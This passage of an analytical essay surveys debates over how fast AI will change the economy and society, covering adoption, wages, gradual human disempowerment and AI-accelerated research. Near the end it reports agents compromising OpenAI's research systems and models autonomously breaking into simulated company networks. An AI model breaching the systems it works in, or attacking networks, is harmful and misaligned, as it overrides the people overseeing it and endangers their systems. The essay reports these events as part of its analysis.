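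One of their examples is a restaurant that learns to predict how many customers it will have. It used to order the same amount of avocado every week, but now it orders a lot in some weeks and little in others. Its waste falls, but its supplier's sales become erratic. The supplier then needs better predictions of its own, as does the grower, and until the firms coordinate, the restaurant's gain partly comes from creating problems for the others.

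An insurer that uses AI to write claims reports has adopted a point solution. It could instead use AI to predict which houses are likely to have burst pipes, and pay for repairs before the damage happens. It would then need plumbers, different contracts and perhaps a regulator's permission, but far fewer people to handle claims. The "power" in the book's title refers to effects like this reduction in claims staff. A new system changes who makes the decisions, and the managers who would lose influence often have the authority to delay it.

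### The claim that AI needs no new wiring

Replying to the essay for the team behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, Scott Alexander argues in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users, when the boldest will set the pace of adoption. A hospital has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff to adopt a sepsis tool, while a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT just types in the treatment plan. Alexander, a doctor himself, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

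He thinks AI spreads this quickly because it is general and in some ways resembles a person. A lawyer can ask a model for help in the same way they already ask a paralegal. Factories needed new wiring and machinery, but office workers already have the computers and internet connections they need to use AI.

The argument for rapid change is strong for early adoption but weaker for adaptation. Factory owners who had already installed electric motors still waited years for the main gains because they hadn't changed the layout of their factories. A doctor who checks her treatment plans with a chatbot may make fewer mistakes, but she still sees the same number of patients in the same building under the same rules. *Power and Prediction* calls this a point solution, meaning an improvement to one task that leaves the rest of the system unchanged.

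The comparison with factories may still overstate how long AI adoption will take. Electrification was delayed largely because factories had buildings and machines that were too good to scrap. An accounting firm has little such equipment, and it can try a new way of working for a week and then drop it. A redesign that took a factory owner a decade might take an accounting firm a year or two, although the firm would still have to persuade clients and satisfy regulators.

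Alexander also rejects hours of use as a measure of importance. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, he writes, and an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. Some media reports suggested this had happened in the White House in 2025, which the government denied. Whether the boldest users determine the pace of change depends on the outcome in question. One official's use of AI can affect a whole country, but average productivity depends on how ordinary firms use it.

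In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) disagrees with Alexander about ordinary users. He told historians in a November 2026 talk that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

### How fast could AI learn from experience?

Alexander objects to the self-driving example, noting that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. He concludes that self-driving cars took two decades to develop because AI learned inefficiently from data, and he sees no reason why future systems couldn't learn at least as efficiently as people.

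That would shorten the learning, but not necessarily the time it takes to prove that a system works. Suppose human drivers cause about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, close to the American rate, and a regulator wants evidence that an AI driver does better. A car that was only as safe as a human would have a probability of e^(−n/100,000,000) of driving n miles without a fatal crash. To get that probability below 5%, the developer needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A hundred test cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take 60 years to cover that distance, but 10,000 cars would take about seven months. Regulators can also use other evidence, such as minor crashes and simulations. The example supports both sides, because a developer can shorten the delay by testing more cars, but can end it quickly only if someone allows thousands of unproven cars onto the road.

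### Could AI do the reorganising itself?

In his most ambitious reply, Alexander argues that AI could remove the obstacles to its own adoption. AI companies are skilled users of AI and face little regulation, so they can adopt each new model at once and use it to build the next. Once they have superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, they could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. He accepts that progress will be continuous, but argues that continuous change can still be dangerously steep, like the slopes of Mount Everest.

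theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, makes a broader version of the claim. The blogger knows of no reason why AI couldn't do any particular thing a person does, including managing other AIs. If a task is missing from the training data, a company can pay people to record themselves doing it. This challenges the expectation that people will keep the work of supervision. But it concerns what AI will eventually be able to do, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about how long the transition will take.

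Suppose the insurer's move to preventing damage takes 30 months: 12 to design the process and write the software, 6 to retrain staff, and 12 to negotiate with employees and get the regulator's approval. If AI does the design and programming in one month, the total falls to 19 months. Even an infinitely fast AI couldn't reduce it below 18 months unless it also changed how the staff and the regulator behaved. A new company with no staff to retrain and no agreements to renegotiate could start after 13 months if the regulator took 12 months to license it. In many industries, reorganisation may therefore happen mainly through new firms replacing old ones, much as new plants adopted the electric layout before old ones did. Customers could see the change sooner this way, but it could be much more abrupt for employees.

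AI can help with the other 18 months by tutoring employees or preparing the regulator's paperwork, but it can't give their consent for them. Alexander would answer that a superintelligence could persuade them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Each side's answer depends on a premise the other rejects. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to reply to Alexander point by point because they thought the two sides were talking past each other. They added that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale", not slightly.

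Narayanan was still defending the framework on The Ezra Klein Show in October 2026 (*Intelligence Isn't Power*, 2026). The title echoes the essay's argument that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that people can limit an AI's power no matter how capable it becomes.

### Misuse without adoption

The argument that AI will diffuse slowly covers employment and economic growth, but slow diffusion offers little protection against people who use AI to do harm. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson described Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as placing AI in the lineage of electricity, the car and the internet. He accepted that jobs and growth would change slowly, but was far more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their reply later that month, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that an attacker doesn't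 have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about misuse, based on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and they became mainly defensive tools because defenders know their own systems better than outsiders do. The need for materials, equipment and practical skill, as well as information, slows biological attacks. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a smooth transition. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and AI might give attackers a similar advantage for a time.

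Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy is resilience: helping schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to withstand attacks and recover from them. But these organisations have to adopt defences through the same slow stages as any other use of AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is poor at the coordination this requires. They also note that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so a hospital that takes three years to replace its software could spend most of that time exposed to attackers who already have the new tools.

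## The case that many small changes add up to a large one

Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change because they think people and institutions adapt slowly. Altman also expects it, even though he thinks AI will improve extremely fast. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he writes that the takeoff has started and that superintelligence is close. A "singularity" usually means a point when AI advances too fast for anyone to predict what comes next. Altman thinks it will arrive in steps small enough for people to get used to each one.

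Altman observes that people quickly take new abilities for granted. Someone who is amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon wonders when it will write a beautiful novel. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expects people to find new things to do and to want, as they did after the industrial revolution. He writes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs. He also says society will get richer so quickly that it can consider policies it never could before. He thinks people "probably won't adopt a new social contract all at once", but that the gradual changes will look large after a few decades.

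Altman attaches two conditions. Developers first have to solve the alignment problem, which he defines as making AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want in the long term. He gives social media feeds as an example of misalignment, because they exploit a user's wish to keep scrolling at the expense of what she wants in the long term. He also warns that a small misalignment can do great harm when hundreds of millions of people use the same system. Developers then have to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country control too much of it.

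In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, James Pethokoukis is sympathetic to Altman's forecast because important technologies have usually taken a long time to raise productivity. But he also reads Altman's essay as an attempt to calm the public by making radical change seem inevitable and easy to digest.

### Four ways small steps become large

Small steps can add up. Suppose that every month an office worker hands an AI system one more task that takes her 20 minutes a week. No single step changes her job much, but after ten years she has handed over 120 tasks. Together they used to fill her entire 40-hour week.

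Small changes compound when each one multiplies the result of the earlier ones. A quantity that grows by 1% a month is 3.3 times as large after ten years and 36 times as large after thirty. If it grew each month by 1% of its original size, it would be only 2.2 times as large after ten years and 4.6 times as large after thirty.

A ratchet makes steps hard to undo. Suppose a government is equally likely each year to want AI to take over another 2% of its decisions or to want officials to take 2% back. If it can do both, the changes tend to cancel out. If it can't take decisions back, perhaps because the officials who knew how to make them have left, AI will on average be making half of all decisions after fifty years, even though the government was no more likely to want AI to gain decisions than officials.

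In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual AI scenarios, the philosopher Petr Jedlička gives railway gauges as a real example of such lock-in. Trains have to fit the track, and each line has to fit its neighbours, so every new mile makes it more expensive to change the distance between the rails. Britain settled its "gauge war" by law in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard.

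Altman describes several feedback loops, in which each step speeds up the next. AI helps researchers build better AI, the value it creates pays for more data centres, and robots may one day build other robots.

The table below compares adding, compounding and feedback. Each quantity starts at 100 and at first grows by 1% a month. In the feedback column, the growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity, so it reaches 2% a month when the quantity has doubled, and the quantity after t months is 100/(1 − t/100).

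| Months | Adding | Compounding | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 150 | 164 | 200 |
| 75 | 175 | 211 | 400 |
| 90 | 190 | 245 | 1,000 |
| 99 | 199 | 268 | 10,000 |

With feedback, the first doubling takes 50 months, the next 25 and the one after that 12.5. The formula reaches infinity after 100 months, though any real process would run short of something it needs before that happened. The three columns look similar for the first year or two, so people can learn little from early experience about which kind of growth they are in.

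### How light became cheap

The economist William Nordhaus studied the price of light because people have always wanted the same service, illumination, while the devices that provide it have changed. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how he burned 20 pounds of wood, and later sesame oil in a Roman lamp, and used a light meter to measure the light in lumen-hours. A candle gives off about 13 lumens, so 1,000 lumen-hours is the light of one candle burning for 77 hours. Producing that much light from a wood fire would have taken about 60 hours of gathering and chopping. The table shows how long the same work could keep a modern light bulb lit.

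| Source of light | Light from 60 hours of work |
|---|---|
| Wood fire | 54 minutes |
| Carbon-filament bulb, 1900 | 10 days |
| Tungsten-filament bulb, 1920 | 5 months |
| Light bulb, 1990 | 10 years |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, early 1990s | 52 years |

Part of the gain since 1900 comes from higher wages, but most comes from better technology. Nordhaus calculated that lighting became 900 times as efficient between 1800 and 1992, an average improvement of 3.5% a year, according to the American think tank AIER. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) estimates that the price of light in Britain fell 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000. That is a fall of 3.9% a year, which a household might not notice from one winter to the next.

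As light got cheaper, people used far more of it. In *Seven centuries of energy services* (2006), Fouquet and Pearson found that the average person in Britain used 6,500 times as much light in 2000 as in 1800, while income per head had risen 15-fold. Evening reading and entertaining had been luxuries, Bresnahan and Gordon write in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"* (1996), but cheap light let people do in the evening what they had done only by day, and in winter what they had done only in summer. This change came from many small drops in price rather than any single one.

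Some inventions also spurred others. According to Bresnahan and Gordon, Edison's bulb led to many inventions in generating and distributing electricity. Cheaper electricity then made home appliances possible.

Lighting is a less convincing example of a smooth curve. From Babylonian lamps to the candles of the early nineteenth century, efficiency improved by only about 0.04% a year. That adds up to 4% over a century, compared with a 31-fold improvement at 3.5% a year. A forecast made in 1790 from past trends would therefore have been far too low. Progress was uneven after 1800 too. Electric filament bulbs improved by 1.6% a year, from 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883 to 14.2 in 1990, according to Human Progress' *lighting costs near nothing now*. Compact fluorescent bulbs then gave 68.3 in 1992, nearly five times as much. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* shows the same pattern over a longer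 period, with the largest gains coming when people switched from candles to gas and from gas to electricity.

Individual households experienced even sharper changes. Gas had largely replaced candles in Britain's total light supply by about 1850, but many families couldn't afford to have pipes installed. Gas companies began to reach them in the 1890s with coin-operated meters. Such a family went without gaslight through decades of falling prices, then got it all at once. Kerosene lamps, which were cheaper to install, had given poorer families some of the benefit since the 1860s.

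Altman assumes that people will see how much has changed when they look back, but official statistics largely missed how much lighting had changed. *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (Nordhaus, 1994) found that traditional price indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600. The indexes tracked what people paid for candles, gas and electricity, but missed most of the improvement in how much light each gave.

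The largest difference between light and AI is how fast their prices fall. British families had two centuries to adjust to a 3,000-fold fall in the price of light. AI prices would fall that much in about 16 years at the rate Zhu estimates, or in about three at the rate Roodman and Bye estimate.

### Why a smooth curve can still be uncomfortable

An exponential curve has the same percentage growth rate throughout, so no point on it marks a sudden change. If a capability doubles every year, it is always 32 times what it was five years ago and 1/32 of what it will be in five years. The point where a graph of it appears to bend sharply upwards depends on the scale and dates chosen for the graph. This is why Altman can write that the curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

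Steady growth in AI's effects can cause a sudden problem when it exceeds what people and institutions can handle, because their capacities don't double every year. Suppose AI displaces 0.1% of a country's workers this year and the figure doubles annually, while the country can retrain 2% of its workers a year. For five years it retrains everyone who needs it. In the sixth year the figure doubles as usual, to 3.2%, which is more than the country can retrain, so some workers have to wait. By the end of the eighth year, 16.4% of workers are waiting, about one in six.

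Altman calls progress exponential, but some of what he describes could be faster. He suggests that AI might help researchers do a decade's work in a year or even a month, and that they can use it to build better AI. If each improvement sped up the next in this way, progress could resemble the feedback column in the first table. That curve is smooth, but nearly all the change comes close to an end date, which an exponential does not have. Whether AI research can accelerate this way is a separate question, but if it does, people could not judge the pace of the later years from the early ones.

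People have got used to AI, but that is also weak evidence that they have adapted to it. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks most people cope by ignoring most of what AI can do. They are busy, so they take a few easy benefits and don't notice how much is left. He says even he hadn't worked out everything he could do with the models of mid-2025. If he is right, much of the adaptation that seems to have gone smoothly hasn't happened yet.

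### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also expect AI to improve in small steps, but fear these steps could end in catastrophe. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover, through decisions that each look reasonable to whoever makes them. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* adds that this could happen even if developers prevented AI systems from seeking power.

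Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why large institutions serve people fairly well. People control institutions directly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Institutions also can't function without people's work and thought, so whoever runs them has to keep enough people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If AI supplies the work and thought, this second source of influence disappears, and the direct controls weaken too.

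In the economy, a company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI gains an advantage, and its competitors have to do the same. As wages shrink, workers have less to spend, and companies earn less from making what workers want. In culture, stories and ideas used to spread only if people repeated them. AI systems can now write and recommend them, and can also keep people company, so what spreads may depend less on whether it is good for anyone.

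Governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If taxes on wages supply 80% of a government's revenue, a strike that stops half of all paid work costs it 40% of its income. If AI companies come to pay most of the taxes and wages supply only 10%, the same strike costs the government 5%. Citizens still have the right to strike and vote, but they have lost most of their leverage.

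People can take each step for ordinary reasons. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions that see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck will rationally remove it. In the earlier insurance example, the employee's checking made up 97% of the cost of the cheap AI summary. A manager looking for savings would cut the checking first, even if she had no wish to put AI in charge.

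An AI assistant that helps one person can also reduce another person's influence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated assistants that each helped one person in a small grid world shared with a bystander. When the assistant could intervene directly and pursued what it inferred to be its user's goal, the bystander lost influence in 96% of the generated settings, compared with 27% when it tried to increase its user's influence instead. Real societies are far more complicated than these simulated grids.

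Competition could spread such effects. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, considers teams of people and AI whose work reflects different values from those of people working alone. If the teams are more efficient, they will outcompete those people despite the difference, and a growing share of important work will drift away from what people value.

### Would people notice and resist?

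People might not stop this because they might not see it happening. Suppose the insurance firm's employee checks every report and finds 100 serious mistakes a year. Because nothing has gone wrong, the firm has her check 10% fewer reports each year than the year before. After ten years she checks only 35% of them. If the AI still makes 100 serious mistakes a year, she finds about 35 and misses 65. The firm records only the mistakes she finds, so the recorded number has fallen by 65%, which looks like a good reason to check even less.

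Military AI could pose the same problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that losses of control may be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority. It suggests following the same systems over long periods. In the insurance example, the firm could check a fixed random sample of reports every year, which would show that the error rate hadn't changed.

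People who do notice can try to use one institution to protect their place in another, for example by voting for limits on automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies can also use their profits from replacing people to lobby governments and shape public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy, taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight. But a company or country that adopts these measures may lose ground to one that doesn't, so they need wide coordination. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

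Jedlička objects that their scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out feedback that would slow the process, especially organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rural rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička expects anticipation of advanced AI to cause conflict, so that years of gradual change could end in a sudden revolt that redirects or halts its development. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

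Jedlička's examples support Kulveit and colleagues in one respect. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had more leverage because the studios still needed their scripts, but such leverage would fade as AI improved. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when the harm is hardest to see.

The claim that people would lose influence is easier to support than the claim that the loss would be permanent. Oil is a partial comparison, because a government that lives on oil revenue needs less from its citizens. Many such governments are unaccountable, which is consistent with the argument. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Institutions built beforehand can apparently outlast the government's dependence on citizens that helped create them, at least for several decades. Norway still needs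 its people as workers, officials and soldiers, though, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a government no longer needed them for those roles either.

### When tolerable steps have an intolerable sum

Altman's conclusion follows from his description of small steps only if people who can tolerate each step can also tolerate the total, which isn't true in general. The office worker who hands over a task every month loses less than 1% of her original working week each time. She may welcome the first 60 handovers, because they remove tedious work and leave her half her job. But if her employer pays her only for the work she still does, the remaining 60 take away her income, although each is the same size as the first.

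The inference is safer when people have time to recover between steps and can reverse the ones they regret. Households that adopted electric light could keep their kerosene lamps, and most had years to decide. An employee whose firm adopts AI has less choice, and the firm may also have little choice if its competitors have already cut their prices.

Judging the change in hindsight is biased, because the people who look back are those for whom it worked out, or their descendants. Altman cites the industrial revolution as a reassuring precedent for jobs, but the textile workers who broke looms would probably not have called it gentle. Jedlička similarly warns that although whole societies have often escaped technological traps, assuming they always will is survivorship bias.

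Mowshowitz objects that some changes, which he compares to decapitation, leave nobody able to adapt. People also can't adapt if they lose the resources they need to live, or if they have to compete with something far more capable than they are. His example is chess. After computers began to beat people, a person and a computer together could still beat a computer alone for a brief period, but then the person added nothing. If other work goes the same way, the stage in which people and AI work well together will feel like successful adaptation, but it won't last.

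Altman can also defend his view with chess, which people still play and watch because they care about what other people can do. He calls this interest in other people a long-term human advantage over AI, and Mowshowitz grants that a chess match loses its meaning if the players are "plugged in" to a machine. This protects work whose value depends on a human doing it, such as sport and perhaps some kinds of care, but nobody knows how much of that work people would pay for.

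A better defence is that people don't have to compete to live well. Retired people live on pensions and savings, even though younger workers could do most jobs faster. If AI made society much richer, everyone could live that way. That would require AI to work for people instead of competing with them for resources, and its benefits to reach everyone. These are essentially Altman's two conditions, so his hope of a gentle outcome depends on them, and the smoothness of the curve does little to support it. Mowshowitz replies that "solve the alignment problem" names the hardest part without explaining how to do it. He also sees a conflict between giving each user wide freedom and making AI serve what everyone collectively wants.

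Mowshowitz offers a defence of Altman's essay for not saying which new policies a richer society should adopt. He argues that such policies involve painful trade-offs, and that anyone who proposes them before they are necessary invites attack and gains nothing. Society could wait until it was rich and then decide with help from superintelligence. OpenAI, however, published policy proposals in 2026.

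Waiting is risky if Kulveit and colleagues are right, because people may have less power to demand a share of the wealth by the time it arrives. Pensioners can rely on their pensions partly because they vote and governments still answer to voters. Mowshowitz expects a very rich world to choose to treat its less fortunate members rather well, but he sees nothing that would force its elite to do so.

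## The case for abrupt disruption

Altman's hope for a gentle outcome depends on people having time to react to each step. Those who expect a shock doubt that people will have that time. The steadily falling price of AI can drop below a worker's wage within months, and AI that does AI research could shorten the wait for each new generation.

### When AI becomes cheaper than a worker

Suppose an employee costs her employer $60 an hour. An AI system can do equally good work, but it costs $400 to do what she does in an hour. That cost falls by a factor of five each year.

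| Time | AI's cost for an hour's work | Compared with the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $400 | 6.7 times as much |
| 1 year | $80 | 1.3 times as much |
| About 14 months | $60 | The same |
| 2 years | $16 | About a quarter |
| 3 years | $3.20 | About a nineteenth |

The costs match after ln(400/60)/ln 5 = 1.18 years, and from then on the employer has a financial reason to switch. The employee could offer to work for less, but she would have to take an 80% pay cut every year to match the falling cost of AI.

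Different occupations could reach this point close together. If the price of having AI do an hour of human work started at the same $400 for all workers who cost between $30 and $120 an hour, AI would undercut the most expensive after nine months and the cheapest about ten months later. At the 40% yearly fall that Zhu estimates for list prices, the gap would be 2.7 years.

The best reply to the case for abrupt disruption is that some tasks are much harder to automate than others. If AI costs $40 today for an hour's worth of work on some tasks and $40,000 on others, and these costs fall fivefold each year, AI would become cheaper than people at the second group about four years after the first. Most jobs mix easy and hard tasks, so most people would lose some of their tasks well before they lost their jobs. Notice periods and the speed limits on diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe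 would add to the delay. People who mainly sell one kind of task, such as freelance translators, are most at risk of a sudden loss of work because a client can switch to AI with the next order.

### Why wages could rise before they collapse

Machines have been replacing workers for two centuries, and wages have mostly risen. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) explained why this might not last. Jobs complement one another, so a computer that keeps a warehouse's records makes the people who load the lorries more productive. While computers do only a few jobs, this effect dominates and wages rise. Once they can do most jobs, no employer will pay a person more than the cost of a machine that does the same work, so wages fall along with computer prices. Hanson assumed that those prices halve every two years, and a wage that fell as fast would lose 97% of its value in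 a decade.

In Hanson's simplest model, the economy grows about ten times faster once machines can replace people. Its growth rate is (a + αh + γp)/(1 − β − γ). Technology in general improves by a = 1% a year, the human population grows by h = 1.5%, and computer prices fall at a continuous rate of p = 35%. The weights α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02 measure how much human labour, other capital and computers contribute to production. These values give growth of 4.3% a year, which doubles the economy every 16 years. When machines can replace people, the weight of 0.25 moves from human labour to computers, and growth rises to 45%, which doubles the economy every 18 months.

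Only people who owned part of this economy could become rich while wages collapsed. Hanson also considers a case in which customers keep paying for human service, perhaps because it confers status. If they spent a constant share of their income on it, wages would rise with the economy even after machines could do everything else.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows how wages could fall while people still have work that machines can't do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can perform every task humans can. In the model, machines take over tasks in order of how much computing power they require, starting with the least demanding. The economy needs all the tasks, so those left to people limit production and pay well. As automation spreads, displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. Firms also build more machines,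 which makes the remaining human work more valuable and raises wages. Wages fall if this investment doesn't keep up with automation.

Their formula and starting values give the wages in this table, with the initial wage set to 100.

| Share of tasks automated | Wage if capital stays the same | Wage if capital doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 61% (the starting point) | 100 | 146 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 |
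| 90% | 36 | 37 |

If capital stays the same, output rises by 31% between the first row and the last, but the wage falls by 64%. Doubling the capital protects workers until machines do about 80% of tasks but makes almost no difference at 90%. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the model, describes this as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

Wages can rise forever if some tasks always remain for people and automation is slow enough. With Korinek and Suh's values, wages can keep rising even if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by up to 18% a year. In their most aggressive scenario, AI can do every task within five years, and wages collapse after about three. In another, AI quickly automates a large share of work, but many hard tasks remain. Wages also collapse in that scenario, but they begin to recover around the ninth year, once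 firms have built enough machines to make workers scarce again.

Korinek and Suh took the time to full automation from a guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away, so these dates are not forecasts. They show that wages can collapse even after a long rise. Employment data so far are too mixed to show whether a collapse has begun.

The collapse also depends on machines becoming perfect substitutes for people. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* argues that if labour and capital remain slightly complementary, wages can stay high even when labour's share of income is low. For example, if that share fell from 60% to 6% while the economy grew twentyfold, total wages would double. This is a good reply to the claim that wages must end up low, but it is less reassuring about the transition, because wages could fall long before the economy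 had grown that much.

### AI that does AI research

Both wage models take the pace of automation as given, but AI that improves AI could raise that pace. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its models to speed up its own research. In the scenario, OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than any human by March 2027, and its methods improve about four times as fast as they would without AI. By September, a later system makes roughly a year's progress every week, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. The public and most of the government learn what is happening only after the company's internal models are far ahead of those on sale.

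The authors considered 2027 plausible, though some expected these events later. In December 2025 they published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier model had. Events in 2026 have instead suggested an earlier date. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) judges that research is speeding up several months ahead of the original scenario.

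Whether this produces an explosion depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop a new generation of AI, and each generation doubles the speed of its research. If every generation requires the same amount of work, each takes half as long as the last, and an endless series of generations would fit into two years. If each requires three times as much work as the one before, the next two take 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though AI does more of the research.

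Looking beyond AI research, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could plausibly bring about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Their main evidence is that the total research effort AI can supply is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort. They ask readers to imagine that everything invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived within ten years. If political events had sped up equally, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day, but leaders would still have needed to sleep, consult and negotiate at the usual speed.

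MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to prepare early for problems such as new weapons and AI-assisted seizures of power. They accept that advanced AI could help solve many of these problems, but some decisions would come before it could help.

The best reply is that a century of progress requires more than research effort. The limits that Amodei sees in biology, such as slow experiments and scarce data, would remain. Such limits are strict for drug development, because doctors have to test drugs on patients, and looser for software and mathematics, where an AI can check much of its own work.

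### How much research AI already does

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of how often its agents complete research tasks that its staff give them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in November, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. In October, the median researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), put the mid-August figure at just over $600.

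Doubling an agent's success rate can more than double the time it saves. Suppose a researcher gives agents ten tasks that would each take her three hours, spends half an hour checking each result and does the failed tasks herself. At a 23% success rate, she needs an average of 28.1 hours instead of 30, a saving of 6%. At 46%, she needs 21.2 hours and saves 29%. Below about 17%, using the agents would take her longer than doing all the tasks herself.

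The figures don't mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and the mix changed between March and October, so part of the improvement may come from better choices. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code to run models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*). As of August, people still did almost all the high-level planning, and in the autumn researchers told OpenAI that agents lacked research judgment.

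Agents can also complete more tasks without speeding up progress by as much. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and experiments need scarce computing power.

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure progress more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier pace, and that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence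 that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress would take perhaps ten times as much research work. Models improve partly because developers use more computing power to train them, which AI assistance doesn't speed up, so software has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving software requires both research work and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, software progress rises with the square root of research work, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times as much work. Researchers also use up the easy ideas faster, which raises the requirement further. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

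Cotra writes that if the speed-up continues to compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But if, by the same calculation, researchers who work ten times as fast only double the pace of progress, then limited computing power and the growing difficulty of new ideas are already holding them back a great deal. METR nevertheless saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The evidence for some acceleration is good, but it comes from a few companies and mostly from tasks with clear answers. It doesn't settle whether AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder.

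Companies can also interrupt the process. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after agents compromised its research systems. In August it placed further restrictions on its Astra models, and the computing power they used for that training fell by 59% in a week. But OpenAI found that more work on other models offset about 85% of that fall, so the restrictions did little to reduce its research as a whole.

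### Three jumps in 2026

Some capabilities improved abruptly in 2026, but the consequences varied. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored below 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. A forecast based on the March scores would have been badly wrong. Yet no employer or government had to respond, because solving these puzzles is not in itself a useful service.

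Progress in hacking has more direct consequences. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a much better protected network without human help in every completed run, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. The model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

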